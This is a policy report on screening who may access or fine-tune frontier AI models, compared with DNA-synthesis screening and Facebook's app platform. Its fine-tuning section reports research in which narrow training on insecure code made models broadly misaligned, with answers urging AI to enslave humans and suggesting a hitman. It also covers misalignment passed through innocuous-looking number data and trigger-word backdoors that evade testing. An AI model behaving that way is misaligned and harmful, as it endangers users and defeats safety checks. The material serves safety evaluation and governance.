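Laws against unauthorised computer access apply even to people who have no contract with the company, which is why Microsoft could sue strangers. These laws less clearly apply to distillation through fraudulent accounts, because the developer granted the access, even though the customer lied to get it.

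### Bans, lawsuits and prosecution

| Remedy | What it can reach | Speed in these cases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | One account, or a group the developer has linked | Under two hours at best | The operator can open new accounts |
| Shared indicators | The same operator at other companies | Not reported | Other companies have to act on them |
| Civil suit | People with no contract, and property such as websites | About five months to file | Defendants abroad may ignore the court |
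| Criminal referral | People whom a government is willing to prosecute | Still in preparation after seven months | The developer cannot make a prosecutor act |

Lawsuits and prosecutions are slower than account bans, but they can lead to damages or a prison sentence, which a person can't escape by opening a new account. However, they require much better evidence. To ban an account, Anthropic needs only to believe that it broke the rules. Microsoft had to identify the people it was suing, and after two months of litigation it had publicly named fewer than half of the ten defendants.

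Where a defendant lives also matters. A US court has far more power over the two people in the United States than over someone in Iran, and British authorities could act against a UK resident if they accepted a referral. A large AI company with customers and assets abroad may have more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous reseller, but it can afford to contest the attribution for years.

Sharing indicators is useful earlier, when a developer knows that several accounts belong together but can't yet name their owner. The US agencies recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and companies that bundle access to many models, because distillers spread their requests among them. The May case suggests that this has limits, since the operator was back on Claude within days even though Anthropic had told other AI companies what it found.

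## Partners who fine-tune a frontier model

Unlike resellers and key thieves, who get access to a model as its developer built it, fine-tuning partners change the model. Checking who they are therefore covers only part of the risk.

An ordinary API customer can influence a model only through what it sends. The contract-review company from the opening section can begin every request with an instruction to think like a property lawyer, but it is still using the same model as everyone else. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the company gets a private version of the model. The training can affect any answer this version gives, and nothing in the prompt would explain the difference.

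In supervised fine-tuning, the partner supplies requests paired with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to answer that way. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program called a reward function grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reviewer can read a sample of the paired answers, but a reward function is harder to review because the reviewer has to predict what behaviour it will reward.

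### Four arrangements, from most control to least

A developer keeps the most control when partners fine-tune through its API. The partner uploads data, the developer's systems train the model, and the partner receives the name of a new model to call but never holds the weights.

In a custom-model project, the developer's staff build a version of the model for one client. They see more of the work than they would if the client used a self-service tool, but they may also change the model more deeply, and the client negotiates terms that outsiders rarely see. The developer's degree of control therefore depends on the contract.

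Other partners start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through the original training. An earlier checkpoint leaves more of the training for the partner to direct. This can include the late stage when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

Developers lose most of their control when they hand over the finished weights. The partner can retrain its copy, run it on its own machines and keep using it after the developer ends the contract.

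| Arrangement | What the partner gets | Who runs the tuned model | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training through the API | A tuned model it can call | The developer or a cloud company | OpenAI, for recent users only; Amazon, for Nova 2 Lite |
| Custom-model project | A model built for it by the developer's staff | Depends on the contract | No developer appears to publish its current terms or checks |
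| Checkpoints | Unfinished versions to train further | Amazon's cloud | Amazon's Nova Forge, after approval |
| Transfer of weights | A full copy | The partner | Open-weight models, for anyone |

### Who offers what, and after which checks

In July 2025 OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o and reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with safety mitigations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists the offer in its comparison of developers, *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025).

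OpenAI is closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only customers that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to train another, and no customer will be able to train one from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

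OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, so the closure may be unrelated to safety. The 60-day rule is nearly useless as an admission check because it admits malicious companies that were already customers and excludes honest newcomers.

Anthropic has offered less fine-tuning access. The institute's November 2025 edition cites fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, through Amazon Bedrock. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to let outside companies fine-tune the restricted cyber models described earlier.

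Amazon, by contrast, lets customers run supervised fine-tuning of its Nova 2 Lite model on Bedrock or on SageMaker, its machine-learning service, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025, also gives customers checkpoints from before, during and after the later stages of training, and lets them mix their own data with Amazon's at each stage. The mixing addresses catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general abilities that can occur when a model is trained only on a company's documents.

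A Nova Forge subscription costs $100,000 a year, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*. Amazon advertises the service as a way to build "your own frontier models", but at launch customers could start building only from Nova 2 Lite, a fast model for everyday tasks. They also got early access to the stronger Nova 2 Pro.

Customers request a Nova Forge subscription in their AWS account and wait for the Nova team to approve it, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*. The published prerequisites are technical, such as administrator permissions and a tag on the account role. AWS does not appear to have published its grounds for refusing applicants. The price will deter casual misuse but not a well-funded attacker.

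AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* documentation describes a Responsible AI Toolkit, which customers can use to train a model to follow Amazon's guidelines and to moderate its answers once it is running. The documentation lists the toolkit as a capability of the service, not a prerequisite. Customers can also build their own safety guardrails, according to the launch notice, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). They host the finished model on AWS, so Amazon can shut it down.

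No American developer appears to have disclosed a private transfer of frontier weights to a fine-tuning partner. AWS holds Anthropic's models only to run them.

### The insecure-code experiment

A partner that passes every check, follows the terms and trains only on data it is entitled to use can still end up with an unsafe model. The best evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and a longer version published in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

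The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with ordinary code and the assistant replied with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. For example, one user wanted a function to copy a file, and the assistant's code copied the file and then gave everybody on the computer permission to change it.

As intended, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had GPT-4o score each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and discarded incoherent answers.

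The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who complained about her husband. When the researchers repeated the training with the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. They call the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour well outside it.

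They chose the eight questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users. The comparison with the original model is the more reliable part of the result, and three control experiments help to explain it:

- Models trained in a similar way on secure code did not show the effect.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class.
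- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly misaligned.

The classroom control is the most informative because the code was the same and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Secretly adding a flaw to a trusting user's work looks malicious, and the model may learn the malice along with the code. This is still a hypothesis, but later studies have found features inside models that fit it, including one that researchers labelled a "toxic persona".

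### Could it happen to an honest company?

Other teams have found the effect with other data. According to Betley and colleagues, *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in three families of open-weight models, including a model with only half a billion parameters. In two of the families, larger models were more misaligned.

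One objection is that nobody would train a product on this material. Most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic, and researchers had designed them to be bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good examples with insecure code in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. An ordinary software company whose code has occasional flaws is far below that share. In the same study, incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but along with incoherence, which a company would probably notice.

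Some honest partners do have data like this, however. Betley and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a model for red teaming, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. A security firm, the kind of company that the cyber programmes admit, could easily assemble thousands of samples of vulnerable code for that purpose. If comments in the code label the flaws as deliberate, the classroom control suggests that the model probably won't become misaligned, but it might if the firm strips out those comments to save space.

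So the risk looks real for a minority of partners and small for the rest. There appears to be no public report of a commercial product going wrong this way, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict harm in practice.

A partner that wants an unsafe model has an easier task, since researchers have shown that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards deliberately.

### Reviewing the training data

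The four parts of a registry described earlier cover the partner's identity and conduct. To catch an honest partner's mistake, someone also has to examine the model, and the most obvious place to start is the data used to train it.

A data review can find openly harmful text, and a code scanner would have found the flaws in the insecure-code dataset. But a reviewer looking for violent or hateful material would have found none, because the harm in the tuned model's answers was not in its training data. Betley and colleagues make this point about developers who screen data for attempts to undo safety training.

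*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a harder case. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the California penal code section for murder. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

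No human reviewer would find anything wrong with those numbers. Registry operators would therefore need to ask where data came from as well as what it contains, and in particular whether another model generated it. Partners also have reasons to resist having their data reviewed. A hospital or a bank fine-tunes a model because it has data nobody else has, and it may not want the developer's staff to read that data.

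### Testing the tuned model

Testing the finished model avoids much of this, because the tester doesn't need to see the data. But the choice of test matters. A developer that only counted refusals would have passed models trained on insecure code, because they typically continued to refuse openly harmful requests.

It would have done better to ask the original and the tuned model a varied set of harmless questions and compare the answers. If a model fails 20% of the time and each answer is independent, 14 answers give a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.8^14). If it fails once in a thousand answers, a 95% chance requires about 3,000. Software can generate and grade that many cheaply, but its grading mistakes start to matter when real failures are so rare.

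Asking the insecure-code models to answer as Python code also raised the rate of misaligned answers, and revealed misalignment in some models that had seemed fine when asked plain questions. Testers should therefore match the partner's real use. For example, if a bank's model fills in structured forms, the tests should have it do the same.

Even a careful test can miss a backdoor. The researchers trained some models to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request, and a tester who doesn't know the word is unlikely to include it. An honest partner could unknowingly introduce a backdoor by fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset it bought.

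A failed test need not end the project. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a fairly small number of good examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different field. Stopping the original fine-tuning early looks less promising. In experiments with an open-weight model from Alibaba, Betley and colleagues found no simple stopping point that kept the coding behaviour and avoided the misalignment.

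Partners that start from early checkpoints may need more testing. When the researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's model on insecure code, the version without the usual later training gave misaligned answers more often than the finished one. They advise caution about the exact figures, because some answers were hard to classify. The result is still a reason for Amazon to test what Nova Forge customers build, but AWS does not appear to have said whether it does.

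### Hosting and repeat tests

A test protects users only if somebody can keep a failed model out of use. When the developer or its cloud company hosts the tuned model, the host can withhold it until it passes and then monitor the traffic, as AWS can on Bedrock. If the partner holds the weights, it can deploy an untested version without anyone else knowing. Removing the partner from the registry would deny it the next model, but it would still have the weights of the current one.

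Partners also need to repeat the test after each round of training and each change of base model, because new data can introduce a problem, and so can a new base model trained on the old data. OpenAI retired fine-tuned versions of o4-mini on 23 October 2026 and recommended the ordinary GPT-5.4 mini instead. A company that loses its model this way may train a different one on the same dataset and assume the result is still safe. The same insecure-code data affected GPT-4.1 far more than GPT-4o, so a pass on one model is weak evidence that the next is safe.

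Governments could require developers to enforce some of this. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options that include refusing access to companies that have previously breached their obligations when modifying a model, and capping the computing power used for fine-tuning. A registry could easily exclude past offenders. A cap would do little about emergent misalignment, because producing it takes very little computing power, and EU law has the same problem.

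### When EU law treats the partner as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can create a new model but does not specify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) specify when this happens.

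Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training) to train a model. The threshold is then 10^25 FLOP. A partner that fine-tunes the model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP has used less than 0.1% of the original compute. Its fine-tuning run would have to be 500 times as large to reach the threshold.

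Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the partner can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for models with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. In the example, this would cut the partner's threshold by two-thirds. A partner that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as a provider only if the developer had not disclosed the figure.

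When a partner fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission decides case by case whether the partner or the original developer made the modification, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. Custom-model projects may fall under a different rule, because a company that has a general-purpose model developed on its behalf and then markets it is the provider, regardless of who trained it.

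A partner that becomes a provider has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too. The partner must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A registry's operator would want to impose similar duties.

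Few partners will take on the duties of a model provider by fine-tuning. The European Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that most companies can build on existing models without the extra duties. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that lightly fine-tunes a model and sells the result under its own brand. That company is the provider of an AI system, but not of the model. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, a separate rule in Article 25 makes anyone who substantially modifies the system its provider, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains.

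The insecure-code experiment shows that the amount of computing used in fine-tuning can be a poor measure of how much it changes a model's safety. One of the experiment's models has 32 billion parameters. If the 6,000 examples averaged about 500 tokens and each was used once, training took roughly 6 × 32 billion × 3 million, or 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The lowest of the Commission's fixed thresholds is more than 50,000 times higher.

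The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that, above that level, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how the modification will change the model's systemic risk. But emergent misalignment surprised even researchers, and producing it took a tiny fraction of that computing power. A regulator could still treat such a model as significantly changed, since the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and has said it may revise its approach as the technology develops. For now, a partner that lightly fine-tunes a model for a use outside the high-risk categories usually has to test the result only if its contract with the developer requires it.

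## Customer screening by gene-synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order began vetting their customers long before AI developers did. A researcher sends the company a genetic sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Most customers use the DNA for ordinary biology, such as developing vaccines, but the service could also supply part of a dangerous virus or toxin. Since 2009, several of the largest suppliers have followed a common protocol for checking orders and customers through a trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The members compete with each other, and no law required them to join.

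### Why competitors agreed

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a short fragment of smallpox DNA. At the time, many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think the industry probably took the story as a warning that real misuse would damage its reputation.

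Companies also wanted a say in regulation. A 2004 US law made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, but defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used in the vaccine. Suppliers worried that they might unknowingly help someone commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

Seven companies formed a first consortium in the summer of 2006 and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A separate group, founded by five German companies, drafted a code under which human experts reviewed worrying matches. Expert time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper check, in which software would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences without human review. Critics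 said this was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two companies had withdrawn the proposal by September.

On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and IDT. Its protocol required human review, so the competitors did not settle on the cheapest standard. The US government may have influenced them. Its work on screening guidance, which began in 2007, gave companies a reason to show that they could regulate themselves, and it published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch.

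### How much of the market it covers

The founding announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, claimed that the five companies had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, including suppliers outside the United States, and still suggested its share was 80%, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The figure is best read as a rough estimate by an interested party, since it stayed the same while membership more than quadrupled.

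Screening looks much less common when measured by number of companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right if IGSC members are much larger than other suppliers.

Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it would overstate the protection, because a refused buyer can try another company. Suppose members handle 80% of orders and refuse 90% of the malicious orders they receive, other suppliers refuse none, and a malicious buyer picks suppliers at random. Each attempt then has a 72% chance of failing, so a buyer who makes five independent attempts has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.72^5).

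### How a supplier checks an order

The current version of the IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol, 3.0, dates from 2024. Like earlier versions, it combines sequence screening with customer screening.

In the original protocol, as Epstein and colleagues describe it, software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one public reference database. The software also translates the DNA into the proteins it could encode and compares those, since different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. A human expert reviews any match with a pathogen or toxin. The company then accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or refuses it.

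Every customer also goes through a basic identity check, usually with their first order. Under version 3.0, suppliers collect a name, organisation and contact details and consult sanctions lists, according to Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. A fuller check follows if the order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help somebody build a dangerous biological agent. It covers:

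- government-issued identification
- the customer's affiliation with a legitimate institution
- a written description of the intended use
- an export control declaration

The supplier has to judge whether the answers are consistent, for example whether the customer seems to have the expertise for the planned work. Most customers never order a sequence of concern, so they don't go through this process.

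The description of intended use is often poor evidence. Suppliers report that many customers write only "research purposes", and the employee reading a longer answer may know little about the organism involved. Email addresses can mislead too. Carter and colleagues heard from suppliers that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts even when they work at well-established universities. A supplier that required a university address would turn them away.

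According to SynBioBeta, the consortium said when describing the 2017 version of the protocol that members supplied only validated end users, not distributors or resellers. Version 3.0 allows sales through third parties but, much like a flow-down term, requires those third parties to attest that they have verified the end user's identity, affiliation and intended use.

The original protocol asked members to keep screening records for eight years. US guidance later recommended the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under a law on biological agents.

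### How the consortium holds members to the protocol

A supplier has to demonstrate its screening to join the IGSC, but EBRC found in 2022 that the consortium did not require any retesting afterwards. It therefore relied on members' promises, without routine audits. The IGSC does not appear to have announced any expulsions or to publish how many orders its members refuse.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a synthesis company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win extra business. That business is G, the gain from cheating, in the earlier condition p × L > G. Without audits, the chance of being caught (p) is low, and the loss if caught (L) may be little more than the loss of membership.

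There is little independent evidence about how well suppliers screen. *Screening State of Play*, a 2024 interview study, drew on input from 18 of the 56 suppliers and other organisations contacted. Fourteen of the 18 were IGSC members, and one was the IGSC itself. The companies with the weakest checks were probably less willing to discuss them.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 suppliers in October 2023, and 36 shipped material that they should have questioned. In MIT Media Lab's *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, the researchers call for suppliers to screen all orders and to ship hazardous sequences only to legitimate scientists whose work a biosafety authority has approved.

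Gammack writes that responsible gene-synthesis companies agree that voluntary screening is not enough and want national standards, oversight and real consequences for suppliers that ignore them. A binding rule would benefit companies that already screen, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

Regular outside tests would show whether members keep their promises. EBRC, a research consortium, planned tests of suppliers' sequence, customer and follow-up checks for 2024 and 2025. But publishing results by company would show malicious buyers which suppliers have weak checks. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for Sentinel Bio, the funder of EBRC's tests, argue in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that disclosures should leave such buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. An auditor could avoid exposing weak suppliers by publishing only industry-wide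 results and giving each company's score to a regulator.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

The US government published its final, voluntary guidance in October 2010. During the consultation, some people proposed a list of approved customers, much like a vetted-partner registry. Officials rejected the idea because suppliers would have to share their customer lists and the approved list would need updating too often. They also declined to let refused customers appeal, saying that companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons.

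In April 2024 a new White House framework put pressure on suppliers of synthetic DNA to follow its screening rules. Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy only from suppliers that did. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. Twist Bioscience (2024), for example, signed a statement promising to tell federally funded customers, and any funding agencies that had received the statement, within 72 hours if it stopped complying. This safeguard depends on the company noticing the lapse and admitting it.

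The framework's first stage was due to take effect in April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order, as quoted by EBRC (2025), called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The deadline passed without a new policy. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that on 2 October 2026, less than two weeks before the stricter stage was due, the government still had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply it.

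The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The rule also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must:

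- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify its customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also stage mock attacks on suppliers and screening systems, an ongoing check that the IGSC lacked. Buyers who break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. L is therefore large for a university, which can't avoid the penalty by changing its name.

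The policy certifies suppliers rather than customers, so it doesn't need a central list of every laboratory that may buy DNA. Each supplier still has to decide which customers to trust.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. They carry out an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for certification. NIST's work also depends on funding that the policy does not guarantee.

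A Senate bill, S. 3741, would require all gene-synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. In November NTI urged Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. Such a law could have effects well beyond the United States, because American buyers make 30 to 40% of the world's purchases and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that the law could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

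They also describe the British and European rules, which the table compares with the American policy.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Funding policy of November 2026 | Guidance of October 2024 | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 |
| Who must comply | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Nobody, because it is voluntary | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
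| Who checks | NIST | No enforcement body | Member states, through audits |
| Maximum penalty | Five years without federal funding, with possible fraud liability | None | Fines of 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| Status in late 2026 | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 | Published | Not yet law, with adoption expected in 2027 |

### DNA orders and AI requests

Gene synthesis and frontier AI both help honest researchers and could help attackers, and in both industries a careful company can lose business to a careless one. OpenAI and Anthropic have already faced this competitive pressure over data retention. A DNA supplier normally cannot see what a customer buys elsewhere, just as an AI developer cannot see the requests a customer sends to other developers.

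Both industries also have customers that no supplier can supervise. A benchtop synthesizer resembles an open-weight model because the buyer can use it without placing an order, though AI developers have even less control over downloaded weights than manufacturers have over synthesizers. The new US policy requires the machines to refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, the policy applies only to new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back old ones.

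Screening DNA orders differs in timing from screening users of AI models, because a DNA order is a single, complete request that the supplier can inspect before making anything. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a paper by the US biotechnology commission NSCEB, describes an order process with one decision point, after the company has screened both the sequence and the researcher. If the company refuses, the customer receives nothing. If it is unsure, it can hold the order while an employee calls the customer's biosafety officer.

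An AI developer rarely has that chance. A customer may send thousands of requests a day and expect each answer within seconds, so software has to make almost all the decisions. If an attack is spread over many requests, the model will have answered most of them before the pattern is clear.

DNA suppliers can also start from official lists of regulated pathogens when deciding whether to look more closely at a customer, although AI is making those lists less reliable by helping people design dangerous sequences that do not resemble known ones. A similar trigger in computer security, such as a request for attack code, would work badly because professional testers make such requests constantly.

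An AI developer that mistakenly approves a customer can cut off access halfway through a project, although the customer keeps whatever the model has already written. A DNA supplier cannot recall DNA it has shipped, and banning the customer affects only future orders. If the misuse is discovered a year later, however, the supplier should still have a record of the order, whereas Anthropic would normally have deleted the prompts under its 30-day rule.

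## Facebook's app platform and the UK open banking directory

Facebook and Britain's largest banks both let outside companies read their customers' data through an API. Facebook admitted those companies under terms that it wrote and enforced itself. The banks must serve any company that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has approved for the purpose, and their systems check a digital certificate before sending data. In both cases, a company that loses access can keep copies of the data it has already received, just as a company that loses access to an AI model can keep the model's answers.

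### What an app developer agreed to

In April 2010 Facebook launched an API that let outside developers build games, quizzes and other apps on its users' data. Two US government lawsuits of 24 July 2019 describe how Facebook policed these apps. The Department of Justice filed its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) to enforce an order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, filed the other *Complaint* (2019). Facebook settled both cases without admitting the allegations, although the Justice Department's complaint quotes the company's internal documents.

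When people installed an app, a screen asked them to approve its access to their data. Facebook then gave the developer data about their friends too, without asking the friends. The Department of Justice lists 30 kinds of friends' data that developers could collect, including birthdays, photos, likes and work history. Friends could opt out, but very few changed the setting. It was on a page about apps, which people who used no apps had little reason to open.

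Developers accepted Facebook's Platform Policy when they registered. The policy required them to request only data they would use to run or improve their app, and prohibited them from selling users' data or passing it to advertising networks and data brokers, even in anonymous form.

These terms were sensible, but Facebook did almost no checking before admitting developers. Developers ticked a box to accept the terms. An automated tool confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review what the policy said. It also routinely granted broad permissions without checking whether the app needed them.

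The platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012. In September 2013, Facebook audited some of them and found that they had made hundreds of millions of data requests in 30 days. One app had made more than 450 million, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An ongoing check should pick up patterns like this early, although the ratio doesn't prove misuse.

Facebook also treated developers differently according to how much they spent. Internal documents from 2013 described an approach in which Facebook would ask apps that spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising to confirm that they needed their data, and would cut off apps that spent less. The government alleged that money also affected how severely and quickly Facebook punished violations.

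In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would no longer get data about users' friends. Existing apps kept their access for another year. After that, Facebook let more than two dozen favoured developers keep theirs under private arrangements, a few of them until June 2018, without telling its users.

### How 270,000 people exposed up to 87 million

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic researcher in the UK, created a Facebook app in November 2013 and accepted the Platform Policy. Two months later Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, approached him. It wanted to target election advertising by voters' personalities, and a published study had found that Facebook likes correlated with personality.

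According to the SEC, the two sides signed an agreement in June 2014 and worked as follows:

1. Kogan's company hired a survey firm, which recruited and paid about 270,000 Facebook users to install the app and take a personality test.
2. The app collected their names, birth dates, gender, locations and likes, along with the same data about many of their friends.
3. Kogan worked out which likes went with which test results, and used this to predict personality scores for tens of millions of friends who had never taken the test.
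4. He matched the scores to Cambridge Analytica's database of voters in 11 US states and sent the company the results.

Under a second agreement, in January 2015, Cambridge Analytica paid £200,000. Kogan handed over names, birthdays, locations, scores and some likes for about 30 million US users in all 50 states. He had separately given data on about 30 million US users to another company, which the SEC does not name.

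The figure of 87 million is Facebook's own estimate, published in April 2018. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later repeated it, finding that Kogan and his company had harvested the data of "up to 87 million people worldwide", as quoted by Out-Law News. This is an upper estimate of the number of people whose data he collected, while the 30 million are the US users whose data he transferred to Cambridge Analytica. If 87 million is right, each person who installed the app exposed about 320 others on average.

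Facebook's policy prohibited the sale, but nothing in the API prevented it. The threat of removal was also almost no deterrent, because L was close to zero in the earlier condition p × L > G. By the time Facebook found out, Kogan had delivered the data and Cambridge Analytica had paid for it, so Facebook could only take away an app he no longer needed.

### Why the certificates of deletion failed

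*The Guardian* reported the transfer on 11 December 2015. Facebook told the newspaper that it would act swiftly against companies that misused data, including by banning them and making them destroy the data. A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day. Within days, both confirmed that Kogan had passed on personality scores. Facebook told both to delete the scores and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica later said it had deleted the scores.

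In June 2016 Kogan signed a settlement with Facebook and attached a certificate that he had deleted the data. In it he also stated that he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and likes as well as scores. Cambridge Analytica sent a similar certificate in April 2017, 16 months after the newspaper report.

The certificates contradicted what the same people had told Facebook in December 2015, which was a good reason to doubt their claim that the data had been deleted. Facebook had no independent way to check that claim. According to the Department of Justice, the company had no organised system for tracking data once developers had taken it, and when it investigated in 2018 it could not establish where most of the data had gone. Even a search of Kogan's computers would have missed a copy stored elsewhere. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that it had seen some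 of the raw data, which suggests that at least one copy survived.

Facebook had other warnings. The SEC alleges that between August and November 2016, some employees in political advertising knew that Cambridge Analytica was naming its advertising audiences by personality trait. This was not proof, since a company could do that with its own survey data, but Facebook could have asked where the traits came from. It had a reason not to ask, because Cambridge Analytica was also one of its advertising clients.

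The ICO found that Facebook had not done enough to make sure that those holding the data deleted it, and noted that Facebook did not suspend SCL Group, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, until 2018. It fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed. The law firm Bird & Bird quotes the commissioner's view that a higher fine would have been reasonable without that limit. Facebook eventually dropped its appeal and paid without admitting liability, according to ITPro's *Facebook agrees to pay £500,000 ICO fine*.

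### App review and suspensions

Facebook introduced app reviews with the second version of its API in 2014. Developers that wanted more than basic data had to explain why they needed it. This gave the platform a real admission check but did nothing about data that apps had already collected.

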